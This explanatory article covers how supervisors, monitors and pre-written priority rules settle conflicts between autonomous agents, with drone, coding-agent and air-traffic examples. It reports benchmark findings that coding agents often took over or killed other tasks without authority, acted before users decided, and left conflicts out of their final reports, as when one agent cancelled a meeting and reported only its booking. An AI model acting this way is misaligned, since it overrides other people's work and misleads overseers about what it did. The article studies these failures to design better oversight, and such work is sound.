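# How human supervisors resolve conflicts between autonomous agents' tasks during operation

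## What a conflict between agents' tasks is, and who can settle it

An autonomous agent is a robot, vehicle or computer program that chooses and carries out actions towards a task without step-by-step instruction, such as a drone that plans its own delivery route or a coding program that edits files and reruns tests until a bug is gone. A supervisor is a person who oversees several agents during operation and may approve, reject or change their actions. When two agents are about to take actions that cannot both succeed, the conflict is settled either by the supervisor or by a rule that people wrote beforehand.

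Engineers call the general arrangement human supervisory control. In the strict definition given by Thomas Sheridan, a professor of mechanical engineering at MIT, a person programs a computer from time to time and keeps receiving information from it, while the computer runs the control loop itself, reading sensors and adjusting motors or valves without waiting for the person. Sheridan divided the supervisor's job into planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening where necessary, and learning from the outcome for the next round of planning. One supervisor can oversee many such loops. A conflict between two of them calls for the supervisor to intervene, unless someone wrote a rule for it during planning.

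The classic settings for this work are power stations, aircraft and factories, but ordinary computer users now do it too. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists products that run software agents side by side: Claude Code has teams of sub-agents, OpenAI's Codex and the code editor Cursor run agents in the background, and Kimi Agent Swarm coordinates up to a hundred on one job. These agents interfere with each other. *HiveMind* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on 15 April 2026 in which 11 Claude Code agents were started at once to write test scripts for security flaws, all through one network connection and one account key. Three failed partway, each after using about 45,000 tokens (the units of text by which such services meter use). The researchers estimate that starting the agents five seconds apart would have prevented all three failures. Operators of drones,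 warehouse robots and driverless cars face the same problem with physical machines, and may lose a vehicle.

### When shared use becomes a conflict

A proposal is an action that an agent intends to take but has not yet carried out. A conflict occurs when two or more proposals or running tasks cannot all succeed. Agents can often share a resource without conflict, as when two programs write to the same disk.

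*ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) consists of 268 cases in which a new task needs a resource that a running task already occupies. It defines the two tasks as conflicting when C₁ + C₂ > C, where C₁ is the capacity the running task takes up, C₂ is the capacity the new task needs and C is the resource's total capacity, or when sharing the resource slows the new task below what it requires. Some resources, such as a file lock or a network port, have no meaningful capacity, so the tasks conflict if they cannot both hold the resource at once. In every case the occupancy must cause the problem, which means the new task must work when the resource is free and work again once the running task releases it.

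*Dynamic Conflict Resolution Using Justification Based Reasoning* (Damm, Fränzle and colleagues, 2019), a study of cars in traffic, defines conflict in terms of goals. Two agents with full information are in conflict if each could reach all its goals provided the other did as it asked, but no joint course of action reaches both sets of goals. The first condition excludes an agent that would fail even with everyone's help. Its task is impossible, and taking something away from another agent would not change that.

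Suppose two drones both need the only charging pad. Drone A is carrying a blood sample and has 20 minutes of battery left. Drone B is inspecting a power line and has 6 minutes left. The operator's rule is "medical first", so A gets the pad. B can't stay in the air until A finishes charging, so it has to land in a field.

A person who looks at both batteries sees that A can wait. If B charges first, both tasks succeed as long as B takes on enough to leave within 20 minutes. If A charges first, A has to be off the pad within 6. The rule uses neither number. (The person should check one more thing, which is whether the laboratory can take the sample a little later.)

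### A shared resource, incompatible effects, incompatible goals

In the charging pad example, the agents conflict over a shared resource. In software, the resource may be a processor, a licence seat or the last free space on a disk. Xie and colleagues describe one agent that has just finished downloading a large dataset and another that needs to install a package but finds the disk full. The second agent empties the Downloads folder, so the first has to download the dataset again.

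Tasks can also conflict without claiming the same thing, because their effects are incompatible. Lyu and colleagues measured such a case on a live cluster run by Kubernetes, software that keeps programs running across many machines. A faulty update had left three services on a bad version, and a repair agent had to find and fix them. Meanwhile, a release agent was preparing a "canary" for one of the three services. A canary is a trial copy that would later take a small share of real traffic, and this one was to match whatever version the service was running. The repair agent listed the services to fix before the canary existed. The release agent read the service's version at 4.5 seconds and created the canary at 6.1 seconds, and the repair agent fixed the three services at 8.2 seconds.

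Both agents reported success, but they left the cluster with a canary on the bad version, waiting for live traffic. If the agents had run one after the other, in either order, the canary would have ended up on the good version. Neither agent lacked resources. One changed existing services and the other added a new one, so a check for two agents writing to the same object would have missed the problem.

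Conflicts between incompatible goals are harder to eliminate. *Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources* (Poudel, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated local power grid with diesel generators, solar panels and batteries, in which two agents had overlapping control of the equipment. One agent aimed for low cost and the other for resilience, meaning full batteries and unused fuel. For the nineteenth hour of the simulated day, the cost agent preferred to draw 0.6 megawatts from the diesel generators and 0.3375 megawatts from the batteries, while the resilience agent preferred to use no diesel and charge the batteries at 0.3375 megawatts. Adding batteries would not end this conflict, because the resilience objective calls for filling those too.

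The remedy depends on the kind of conflict. At the charging pad, both proposals amount to "charge now", so they can't both be carried out, but both tasks can still be done in the right order. The right order would also have saved the canary, as would telling the release agent in time that the version had changed. On the power grid, someone has to accept less. A conflict can also change from one kind to the other when the numbers change. If drone A also had only 6 minutes, there might be no order that saves both flights, and someone would have to decide whether the sample or the aircraft matters more.

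### Contradictory instructions and disputed facts

Some apparent conflicts between agents come from the supervisor's own instructions. *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* (2017) describes how this happens inside a single agent, when an obligation forces an action whose results rule out what a goal requires, or a prohibition covers the action that would serve the goal. For example, a supervisor may create such a conflict by telling drone B to finish the whole line today and also to land whenever its battery drops below 30 percent. Choosing between agents does not resolve this, so the supervisor has to change an instruction. Contradictory instructions can also occur alongside a conflict between agents. An operator whose standing orders include both "medical first" and "never lose an aircraft" may not notice the contradiction until two drones arrive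 at one pad.

A disagreement about facts is different again, and easier to settle. In Damm and colleagues' running example, a car is approaching an obstacle in its lane while another car comes up from behind in the next lane. The first car will pull out after the other has passed if the other is fast, and before it if the other is slow. Its radar indicates a fast car and its lidar (a laser range sensor) a slow one, so no single plan suits both readings. Then the other car transmits its speed. If the first car's software gives that message more weight than its own sensor readings, the apparent conflict is resolved without either car giving anything up.

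*Different Types of Conflicting Knowledge in AmI Environments* (2014) notes that, in smart environments filled with sensors, such contradictory readings may occur within one agent or across several. Damm and colleagues therefore order the remedies from least to most demanding for the agents: share observations, then plans, then goals, and only then negotiate over which goals to drop. The same order makes sense for a human supervisor, who might otherwise delay a blood sample because of a faulty battery gauge.

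### Consent, exception and mixed initiative

Systems differ in how much a supervisor has to do before an action goes ahead. Two standard terms for this come from aviation, and Billings (1991) set them out in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, written for NASA. Under management by consent, the automation works towards its assigned goals on its own but needs approval before each new phase of flight or certain critical procedures. His example is the Airbus A320, which would not start a programmed descent from cruising altitude until the pilot enabled it. Under management by exception, the automation performs every action the mission requires unless the pilot objects. Flight management systems of that time could already fly an entire mission this way.

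Billings leaned towards consent because it keeps pilots aware of what the aircraft is about to do and gives them a chance to stop it. But he thought the consent had to be informed, and that nobody yet knew how to keep it from "becoming perfunctory". Later experiments have compared the two arrangements directly.

Mixed-initiative control is looser than either, because the person or the machine may start, propose or change a step. *Mixed-Initiative Interaction*, a set of three magazine essays, describes it as a flexible strategy in which each side contributes what it does best when that is most useful. Jiang and Arkin (2015), writing about human-robot teams, object that the usual definitions don't explain "initiative", and they start from its dictionary sense, the power or opportunity to act or take charge before others do. At the charging pad, drone B's software might propose that B charge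 first, and the supervisor might accept the idea but shorten B's time on the pad.

None of these terms by itself determines how a conflict is settled, because each covers only how a single action goes from proposal to execution. For example, a supervisor working by consent may review drone A's request to land on the pad, find it reasonable and approve it. If drone B also needs the pad but the request doesn't mention drone B, the supervisor has decided a conflict without knowing there was one.

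### Three ways to settle a conflict

People can write a rule in advance, as Agyemang and colleagues did after their accident. Their scheduler orders tasks by priority level, then by estimated cost (lowest first), then by arrival. *Communication-Efficient Digital-Twin Coordination for Heterogeneous LLM Embodied Agents over Computing Power Networks* (2026) does much the same for robot arms. When several intended actions need the same exclusive resource, the software compares them on a fixed list of criteria, and the first criterion on which they differ decides which action survives. Such rules are fast and give the same answer every time, but a fact the author left out cannot affect the result, which is how drone B ended up in a field.

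The person on duty has no part in bargaining between agents, and somebody has to set the procedure beforehand, including what happens if the bargaining fails. Poudel and colleagues tried three procedures on their power grid. In the trials they describe in detail, two agents negotiating directly agreed after 5 rounds, and two agents working through a mediating agent agreed after 9. The third procedure was a fixed formula that averaged the proposals and gave more weight to an agent the closer it moved to the previous average. It had produced no agreement by the limit of 10 rounds, because the resilience agent would not switch from charging the batteries to discharging them. The last average then took effect by default, which is itself a rule written in advance.

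The second way is to let the supervisor decide when the conflict arises. Xie and colleagues hold that an agent without explicit authority should first try to do its task without touching the one already running. If the two cannot safely coexist, it should explain the conflict and its impact and let the user decide. To see what agents actually do, they ran 17 language models through three coding-agent programs. The agents had full technical control over the running task, and no person had to approve their commands. In 44.5% of runs, the agent finished its own task and the running task failed. In 31.9% of those runs, the agent's final message mentioned neither the conflict nor how it had handled it. Every run was designed to contain a conflict, so these figures don't measure how often conflicts arise in ordinary use. They do suggest that a supervisor cannot count on being asked, and that the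 later agent may override the running task unless someone has arranged for a person to decide.

Asking the user about everything also has drawbacks. St. Amant observed in *Resolving conflicts in collaborative human-computer interaction* that software very commonly hands responsibility to the user as soon as it detects a problem. An appointment program of this type warns that a time slot is taken but does nothing to fix the clash. He listed better habits, including suggesting slots that are unlikely to clash, explaining recommendations, and removing options that would probably lead to another conflict. Each saves the user some work, which matters much more when supervising a dozen drones than when managing one calendar.

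The remaining way is a rule that settles most conflicts and escalates the rest to the supervisor. *LeaseGuard* (2026), a design aimed at the same takeovers that Xie and colleagues measured, follows this pattern. Its rule protects a healthy running task and tries to complete the new one without displacing it, by capping the new task's resource use, finding a substitute resource, or making the new task wait. Deliberately displacing the running task requires an explicit override of limited scope. If a person holds the power to grant that override, the rule settles routine cases and leaves the person to decide those in which one task must give way.

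For the drones, an escalating rule might be "medical first, unless the other aircraft would be forced down; then ask". This handles the case that plain "medical first" gets wrong, but the person asked has less than 6 minutes to notice the question, understand it and answer, and may be busy with another drone. The operator therefore has to decide in advance what happens to the pad if no answer comes.

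## Detecting a conflict and bringing it to the supervisor

A supervisor can resolve the conflict over the charging pad only if it is detected while both drones are still in the air. A monitor, a program that compares all the agents' plans, can detect it. Each agent declares what it intends to do, and the monitor checks whether the plans conflict. If they do, the affected work pauses and the supervisor receives an alert.

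### Testing what the agents declare

A declaration has to contain the information the test needs. If drone A declares only that it will charge, the monitor has very little information to test. If A declares that it needs the pad for 30 minutes and has to start within 20, and drone B declares that it has to start within 6, the monitor can detect the conflict and offer the supervisor the order that saves both flights.

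Two bookings for a resource that only one agent can hold clash if each begins before the other ends. For a resource with a fixed capacity C, the monitor can use the ClashBench test, C₁ + C₂ > C, where C₁ and C₂ are the amounts the two tasks need. For example, a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory cannot hold a running task that uses 16 and a new one that needs 12. With more than two agents, the monitor has to add up all the claims that overlap in time. Three tasks that need 10 gigabytes each pass every pairwise test on this card, since any two need only 20, but together they need 30.

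Agents have to declare more for a monitor to detect incompatible effects. In the canary case, a list of what each agent planned to write would have shown no overlap. The release agent would also have had to declare that it had read the service's version, so that the monitor could match this against the repair agent's plan to change that version.

Even a correct sum doesn't prove that one task is blocking another, because tasks fail for many reasons. Xie and colleagues therefore ran every candidate case before admitting it to ClashBench. The new task, unchanged, had to succeed with the resource free, fail or fall short while a healthy running task demonstrably held the resource, and succeed again once that task released it. If an installation failed on a full disk but someone had also misspelt the package name, it would still fail after the space was freed, and the last check would expose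 the second problem.

A monitor on a live system usually can't run that last check, because the check would force the running task to release what it holds, which is the harm the monitor is meant to prevent. The monitor can still look up which process holds a lock and whether that process is doing any work. If a spare copy of the system exists, the monitor can try the new task there.

Conflicts also differ in whether they produce an error message. ClashBench covers 55 types of resource, mostly in computers (248 cases) but also in everyday planning, such as meeting rooms and shared budgets (20 cases). Xie and colleagues sort them into five categories. The table shows the share of runs in which the agent deliberately interfered with the running task, and the share in which the new task succeeded while the running one failed.

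| Category | How the tasks get in each other's way | Deliberate interference | New task succeeded, running task failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive overwrite | The new task can replace shared data without any error | 69.4% | 54.3% |
| Lease or lock | The running task explicitly owns the resource | 52.5% | 54.5% |
| Name collision | Both need the same port, file path or other name | 84.0% | 48.6% |
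| Elastic capacity | Sharing makes the work too slow | 27.3% | 13.9% |
| Quota exhaustion | Too little of a finite pool remains | 51.0% | 46.5% |

A monitor would add most for passive overwrites, because the agent may otherwise get no warning. But running tasks fared just as badly with locks, even though a lock is itself a warning.

### When the agent that finds the conflict also acts on it

ClashBench had no separate monitor, so the later agent had to notice the conflict itself. In 44.5% of all runs, that agent finished its own task at the expense of the task already running. The rate ranged from 25.2% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 61.2% for Qwen3.8-Max, both in Claude Code.

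Agents' failure to notice conflicts explains only part of this. They explicitly recognised the conflict in 64.7% of runs, and in 68.5% of those they went on to interfere deliberately. Another language model made these judgments from the full transcripts, and when the researchers checked 50 of its verdicts on interference by hand, 98% were right. In one run, an agent had to book a room for eight people, but a recurring team meeting had already taken the only suitable one. The agent cancelled the meeting, booked the room, and reported only that the booking had gone through.

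In 65.6% of the runs in which the agent reported the conflict to the user, it interfered before the user could decide. It stopped and left the decision to the user in only 19.4% of them. A supervisor may therefore receive an accurate alert about a conflict that the agent has already settled.

Xie and colleagues also tried a protective instruction, which told the agent that the environment was shared and asked it to avoid affecting existing work. Takeovers fell by 5.85 percentage points, to 38.2%. Agents recognised conflicts about as often as before but escalated them more often, by 4.87 points. An instruction authorising the agent to stop local processes if necessary raised takeovers by 6.05 points. The wording of instructions therefore affects how often takeovers happen, but it is not a reliable way to protect an important task.

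Requiring approval before an agent acts on a process it didn't start would be a stronger safeguard. These tests can't show how well that works, because tool use needed no approval in any of them. A coding program that asks first might produce far fewer takeovers but more questions. Most combinations of case, model, program and instruction also ran only once, inside a sandbox on a single machine.

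The program around the model also affects whether an agent interferes with another task. When Xie and colleagues gave the same model the same case in Claude Code and in OpenCode, the two runs differed on whether to interfere 17.9% of the time. In one of these pairs, the agent in Claude Code refused to end the other task without authorisation, while the agent in OpenCode ended it. An operator who has tested a model in one program should test it again before moving it to another.

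Benchmarks of contradictory information give some further evidence that finding a conflict is easier than dealing with it. *CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 600 computer tasks in which other agents sent outdated reports, issued contradictory instructions or competed for files and permissions. The task instructions told the agent about the contradiction, so it only had to find out who was right and act accordingly. The researchers compared two kinds of task in 12 of the 20 scenarios. The models passed 28.1% of the tasks that required only investigation and 11.0% of those that also required a repair, such as reverting a change or handing over a lock.

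The gap probably overstates the difference because a task counted as passed only if the agent met every requirement. When Lai and colleagues instead averaged the share of individual requirements met, the gap was 7.9 points after adjusting for the control scenarios and was not statistically significant.

### Pausing the affected work

Once the monitor has found a conflict, something has to stop until the supervisor decides. Usually that should be the new proposal, because the agent hasn't started on it and loses only time. One agent in ClashBench instead suspended another task's processes to free the processor, without the agreement of that task's owner. It called this "less destructive" and resumed the processes later.

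Drone B uses up its 6 minutes whether it flies or hovers beside the pad, so "pause" has to be defined for each kind of agent at each stage of its work. *A Mechanism for Smoothly Handling Human Interrupts in Team Oriented Plans* (Farinelli, Marchi and colleagues, 2015) does this for teams of robotic boats that take water measurements. An operator sometimes has to pull a boat out of the plan, for instance because its battery is low or a manned vessel that the boats can't perceive is approaching.

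The team's plan is a coloured Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move between places. Each place stands for a stage of the plan, such as "following the assigned path", and each boat has its own token. A transition fires, moving tokens on, when a given event occurs and the required tokens are present.

An interrupt is an extra branch in this diagram. When the operator triggers it for a chosen boat, a transition moves that boat's token from the "following the path" place to a separate small plan, such as going to a station for a new battery. The boat can't advance in the main plan while its token is there, but the other boats keep going. When the small plan ends, the token returns to a place that the designer chose beforehand, and the boat continues with the locations already assigned to it. A second version, the general interrupt, moves the tokens of all the boats at that stage. The boats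 then gather at a safe position and wait for the operator to send them back to work.

Farinelli and colleagues compared this with a plan without interrupts, in which the operator had to abort the whole mission, run the battery-change plan, and then re-enter the unvisited locations to start a new mission. They simulated teams of three or five boats with 20 or 30 locations to visit. The interrupts helped most with three boats, 30 locations and a 20-second battery change, where they cut mission time by 48% and the operator's clicks by 80%. In the other seven configurations, they cut time by 6.3% to 27% and clicks by 64% to 75%.

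Some of the time saved is due to the comparison plan without interrupts, in which every other boat sat idle while one got its battery. Farinelli and colleagues point out that the operator could have given the idle boats new plans, which would have saved time but taken more clicks. When the event was a general alarm, all the boats had to stop under either method, and the researchers found no significant difference in mission time, though clicks still fell by 16% to 68%.

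No human operators took part. The simulation assumed that the operator always triggered the right interrupt for the right boat, and it counted clicks without timing them. The results therefore show how many clicks a well-designed pause can save once the operator has noticed the problem, but not whether a busy operator would notice it.

The same mechanism would work for a conflict between two agents. The monitor could move one drone's token into a holding plan and alert the operator, and the operator's answer would move the token back. The boats' control software could already provide part of this alert, since a designer could mark an event so that the operator's screen showed the position and path of the boats concerned. For a conflict over the charging pad, the screen would also have to show both drones' battery levels and the minutes left to decide.

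Somebody also has to end the pause. Lai and colleagues found that even the best models failed at more than 58% of closing actions, such as releasing a shared lock or handing a task to another agent. If an agent finishes but keeps its lock, the resource looks occupied when it is free, and the next agent that needs it will trigger a false conflict alert.

### False and missed alerts

A false alert reports a conflict between compatible proposals. A missed alert is a real conflict that the monitor fails to report. Suppose a monitor checks 1,000 pairs of proposals, roughly the number there are when 45 agents each make one proposal, and 10 of the pairs conflict. The monitor catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the compatible pairs.

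On average, it produces 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 genuine alerts and 0.02 × 990 = 19.8 false ones. The supervisor receives about 29 alerts, and about a third of them are genuine. In general, if p is the share of pairs that conflict, h the share of conflicts that the monitor catches and f the share of compatible pairs that it wrongly flags, then

share of alerts that are genuine = hp / (hp + f(1 − p)).

Catching every conflict would raise the share of genuine alerts only from 32% to 34%, while halving the false-alert rate to 1% would raise it to 49%. The frequency of conflicts matters even more. If 100 of the 1,000 pairs conflicted, 84% of the same monitor's alerts would be genuine. A monitor that did well in a test with many conflicts may therefore produce a larger share of false alerts in ordinary use, where conflicts are rare.

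The example also has one missed conflict for every 2,000 pairs. An operator can usually reduce misses by making the monitor more sensitive, but that brings more false alerts. The right balance depends on the harm each error does. A missed conflict at the charging pad may lead to the loss of a drone, while a false alert takes some of the supervisor's time, which adds up as alerts multiply. More sensitivity doesn't help if an agent never declared its plan, because the monitor has nothing to compare.

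### What alerts do for air traffic controllers

Air traffic controllers have worked with conflict alerts for decades. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024) describes the short-term conflict alert, which leaves the controller only a short time to prevent a collision, as air traffic management's last line of defence. A conflict probe projects aircraft paths further ahead and warns the controller if two aircraft are likely to come too close several minutes later.

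The probe used by controllers of high-altitude traffic in the United States has two main grades of alert. It gives a red alert when the predicted paths come within the minimum separation, which is 5 nautical miles horizontally, and a yellow alert when only the boxes around those paths do. The boxes allow for uncertainty about where each aircraft will be. Larger boxes produce more alerts, but most of the extra ones are false.

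The probe also has a rule for when to show a conflict to the controller. In the version then in service, a conflict with probability p appeared 10 + 10p minutes ahead, so one that was barely possible appeared about 10 minutes ahead, one with an even chance 15 minutes, and one that was certain 20 minutes. Waiting lets some doubtful conflicts disappear before anyone has to look at them, but it leaves the controller less time to deal with the rest.

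Willems, Masalonis and colleagues (2016), in *Separation Management Human-in-the-Loop Simulation*, set out to learn how reliable the probe had to be before controllers would accept its alerts on their main radar display. At the time, the alerts appeared only on a second display, meant for an assistant. Eight experienced controllers, working alone with both displays, each handled 12 simulated sessions of busy traffic. The researchers planned five levels of reliability, from 59.9% to 85.7%. They defined reliability as the share of all the probe's judgments that were correct, whether it raised an alert or stayed silent. (By that measure, the monitor in the example of 1,000 pairs is 98% reliable, even though two thirds of its alerts are false.)

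The five planned reliability levels never took effect because a change to the simulation software had stopped the chosen settings from reaching the probe. Every session ran with the same box size and timing rule. The researchers found out only during the analysis, when the results didn't fit the levels they thought they had set. Willems and colleagues still conclude that controllers will accept a probe less reliable than the one in service, because the eight in the study used the test probe and rated it as useful. They may be right, but all eight came from the national user team for the control software and had no session at the higher planned levels for comparison, so the study can't establish a minimum reliability.

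Three other things did vary as planned: where the alerts appeared, whether the probe used the older or an improved prediction method, and whether the simulated radar data contained errors. The researchers found that the radar errors had few effects, if any, that would matter in operation. Controllers reported many nuisance alerts only when the older method was used on the main display. That was also the only condition with yellow alerts on the main display, so either the method or the yellow alerts could be responsible.

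Controllers who had sent an aircraft to an altitude that would cause a conflict corrected the instruction sooner when the main display showed an alert. The correction took 25.6 seconds on average with an alert on that display (10 cases) and 62.6 seconds without one (12 cases). The second display showed an alert in all 22 cases, but the controllers were too busy to look at it. One of them saw two aircraft heading for a gap of about 6 nautical miles and asked aloud, "How are you two not red?" The probe had correctly flagged the pair in yellow on the second display, but the controller had missed the alert.

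Moving the alerts to the main display also had drawbacks. Controllers switched departing aircraft to the next sector's radio frequency correctly and on time in 79.0% of cases, compared with 82.8% when the alerts stayed on the second display. Observers' ratings suggested that controllers were less aware of the overall traffic because they reacted to the probe instead of looking for conflicts themselves.

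Some controllers used the main display much like a way to declare an intention and have it tested. They typed a new altitude into the workstation before giving it to the pilot, and waited to see whether an alert appeared. In 12 cases an alert appeared, and the controller entered a different altitude an average of 6 seconds after the first. To avoid a conflict between two aircraft, one controller tried moving one of them from 33,000 to 34,000 feet on the workstation and saw that this would create a second conflict. The controller instead kept the aircraft at 33,000 feet and turned it 10 degrees to the right.

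## Priority and comparison functions written before operation

An operator who writes down beforehand how to choose between proposals can spare the person on duty many questions about the charging pad. A priority function gives each proposal a number or rank, and the highest wins. A comparison function takes two proposals and returns the preferred one or "neither".

### Fixed rankings

The simplest priority function ranks the agents. *Situation Aware Locomotion for Dual Mobile Cobots in Shared Environments* (2026) uses such a ranking as a baseline for two arm-equipped mobile robots that share a work area. Whenever the software predicts a conflict, Robot 1 continues towards its next waypoint, while Robot 2 stops or moves to a waiting point outside the shared zone. The rule doesn't depend on what either robot is carrying or what its arm is doing. It also has no procedure for a blocked path,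 so if something stops Robot 1 inside the zone, Robot 2 could keep waiting.

A designer can instead rank types of action, as "medical first" does. *Embodied AI in 6G Networks* (2026) proposes four levels. Commands from people and emergency stops come first, then certified collision avoidance, then actions critical to the mission, and finally efficiency and comfort. A ranking this coarse leaves many ties. If both drones need the pad for critical missions, they rank equally, and the choice between them has to be made some other way.

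### A strict order of criteria

One way to separate two proposals is to add more criteria in a strict order. The rule compares the proposals on the most important criterion and moves to the next only if they tie. Mathematicians call this a lexicographic order, because dictionaries sort words the same way, letter by letter. The scheduler that Agyemang and colleagues wrote for their coding agents uses this kind of order.

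Researchers on driverless cars have developed the idea furthest, under the name "rulebooks". *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019) assumes that a car must sometimes break a rule for a greater cause, so the designer has to specify which violations are worse. In *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021), every rule belongs to a priority class. If the most important rules that two planned paths break are in the same class, the better path is the one whose worst violation is smaller. If those violations are equal, the comparison moves down to lower-priority rules.

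The 2019 version is less complete on purpose. Two rules may be in strict order, have the same rank, or have no defined order at all. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) gives the resulting comparison. Let r(x) be the amount by which option x violates rule r. Then x is at least as good as y if

for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), there is a higher-priority rule r′ with r′(x) < r′(y).

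In other words, wherever x does worse than y, x must do better on something more important.

At the charging pad, the options are "A first" and "B first", and the rules might be "don't lose an aircraft" and "don't delay the sample". Letting A go first breaks the aircraft rule, and letting B go first breaks the sample rule. B therefore goes first if the operator ranks the aircraft rule higher, and A goes first if the sample rule ranks higher. If the operator leaves the rules unordered, neither option is at least as good as the other, and the comparison correctly returns "neither" because nobody has decided which rule matters more.

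A strict order also takes no account of the size of losses on lower-ranked criteria. If the sample is ranked first, a one-minute delay would outweigh the loss of any number of drones.

### Weighted scores

A weighted score lets a large difference on one criterion make up for a small one on another. The designer scores each proposal on each criterion, multiplies by the criterion's weight, and adds the results. Suppose the operator scores the two drones from 0 to 1 on urgency and on battery shortage:

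| Drone | Urgency | Battery shortage | Total with weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Total with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (blood sample) | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| B (power line) | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

With weights of 0.7 for urgency and 0.3 for battery shortage, A scores 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69 and B scores 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.52, so A gets the pad. With equal weights, B gets it. If w is the weight on urgency, the scores are equal when

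0.9w + 0.2(1 − w) = 0.4w + 0.8(1 − w),

which gives w = 0.6/1.1, or about 0.55. Two careful operators could easily choose weights on opposite sides of that number.

It helps to test weights with extreme values before putting them into service. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, drone B would score only 0.58 even if its battery shortage were 1.0, so no battery reading could get it onto the pad ahead of A. The same is true for any urgency weight above about 0.62. An operator who wants a nearly empty battery to override urgency needs a separate rule for that.

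*Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* and *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) both describe weighted scores as the special case of a rulebook in which all rules have equal rank. Under the comparison above, however, equal rank means that one option counts as at least as good as another only if it is no worse on any rule. Someone still has to choose weights to rank two options when each is better on a different rule.

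The calculation also scores each drone separately, although the supervisor needs to choose between two orders of charging. Damm and colleagues instead give a value to each combination of goals. In their motorway example, car A's goals are to drive fast and to change lane at once, car B's goal is to drive fast, and both cars aim to avoid a collision. The cars choose the most valuable combination that some joint plan can achieve. Here that is no collision and B driving fast, so A waits to change lane. At the charging pad, charging B first allows both flights and charging A first allows only A's, so B would go first under any weights that value both flights together more than A's alone. The drawback is that the number of combinations grows quickly, from 32 for the five goals in the motorway example to 1,024 for ten goals.

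### When the scores keep changing

Scores may also change while the agents work. Towle and Nicolescu, in *Fusing Multiple Sensors Through Behaviors With the Distributed Architecture*, describe a simulated robot whose goals compete for control of its motor. Each goal has three measures of how far it is from completion: the distance left, the turn the robot would have to make, and the time left before it must start. The software divides each figure by the largest such figure among the competing goals and subtracts the result from 1. It then averages these numbers with a counter that rises by 0.01 each time the goal fails to get the motor. The goal with the highest average gets the motor, and a tie goes to the goal whose request came first.

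The robot normally visited the nearer of two targets first, but it visited the farther one first when that target had a much earlier start time. It switched back and forth between targets at the beginning of one test, and again in another when a detour around a wall left it almost equally far from both. When two targets rank almost equally, a small movement is enough to change which one ranks first.

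Dividing by the largest competing figure can also let a goal with no chance of winning reverse the order of two others. Suppose scores depend only on distance and turning angle. Goal 1 is 10 metres away and needs a 90-degree turn, while goal 2 is 20 metres away and needs a 30-degree turn. Goal 2 wins with a score of 0.33 against 0.25. Now add a third goal that is 20 metres away and needs a 180-degree turn. It scores 0, but it raises the largest turn from 90 to 180 degrees, so goal 1 now wins with 0.50 against goal 2's 0.42. Dividing by fixed limits, such as the width of the site and 180 degrees, would prevent this.

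*S5-SHB Agent* (2026), a smart-home system, uses several forms in sequence. A command from the safety agent always wins. In other conflicts, a language model chooses with the full context. If that fails, each agent receives the score

S = 0.6a(1 − 0.5c) + 0.4π,

where a is its past acceptance rate, c its past conflict rate and π its fixed priority. If the scoring fails too, fixed priority decides. Nothing in this score describes the command at issue, so an agent with a good record could win with a trivial request.

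### Pairwise comparison and cycles

A designer may find it easier to compare two proposals directly than to give each a number. For a finite set of proposals, a priority function can replace a comparison function exactly when the comparisons are complete and transitive. Comparisons are complete if, for any two proposals, one ranks higher or the two tie. They are transitive if, whenever x ranks at least as high as y and y ranks at least as high as z, x also ranks at least as high as z.

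The replacement scores each proposal by counting the proposals in the set that it is at least as good as, including itself. If x is better than y, then by transitivity x is at least as good as every proposal counted for y. The count for x also includes x itself, which the count for y does not, so x gets the higher score. Equal proposals get equal scores.

This fails if the rule is not transitive. Suppose a third drone, C, also needs the pad, and the rule gives priority to whichever of two drones is ahead on at least two of three criteria.

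| Drone | Urgency | Battery shortage | Minutes already spent waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 8 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.8 | 3 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.5 | 12 |

A beats B on urgency and waiting time. B beats C on urgency and battery shortage. C beats A on battery shortage and waiting time. A priority function would have to give A a higher number than B, B a higher number than C, and C a higher number than A, which is impossible.

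If the software compares two drones and then compares the winner with the third, the drone left out of the first comparison always gets the pad. Starting with A and B gives the pad to C, starting with B and C gives it to A, and starting with A and C gives it to B. The result therefore depends on the order of comparison, but an operator who looked only at pairs would see nothing wrong.

Tolerances can also produce cycles. Suppose the drone with the earlier deadline gets priority, unless the two deadlines are within 5 minutes, in which case the drone with the emptier battery does. Three drones have deadlines in 10, 14 and 18 minutes and batteries at 30%, 20% and 10%. Based on battery, the 14-minute drone gets priority over the 10-minute drone, and the 18-minute drone gets priority over the 14-minute drone. But the 10-minute drone gets priority over the 18-minute drone, because their deadlines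 are 8 minutes apart. Sorting deadlines into fixed bands (0 to 5 minutes, 5 to 10 and so on) would prevent these cycles, though two drones with deadlines a few seconds apart could then fall into different bands.

Any failure of transitivity shows up in some group of three proposals, so a designer can test for it before operation. A computer can check all 1,140 groups of three in a sample of twenty proposals almost instantly, but the test covers only that sample. Incomplete comparisons, such as those of a rulebook with unordered rules, also have no exact equivalent in a priority function, because the function assigns numbers, and any two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

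### Scoring a supervisor's conflicting instructions

A supervisor may write many instructions over time without checking whether they are compatible. *Resolving Conflicts in Agent Guidance* (Myers and Morley, 2002) describes a method for handling such conflicts. Its test system, TIGER, simulates trucks and helicopters that gather information and respond to emergencies after a natural disaster. Each vehicle has its own agent and can do one task at a time. The supervisor gives the agents guidance, such as "Adopt medical emergency tasks that involve more than 5 people".

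In an earlier version, the agent discarded any plan that violated its guidance, so contradictory guidance could leave it with no plan. It also had no plan if an emergency arose while every vehicle was busy. The plans for responding needed a free vehicle, and the agent discarded the only other plan, which was to ignore the emergency, because it violated the guidance.

The revised method works as follows:

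1. The agent collects the plans that it could carry out now.
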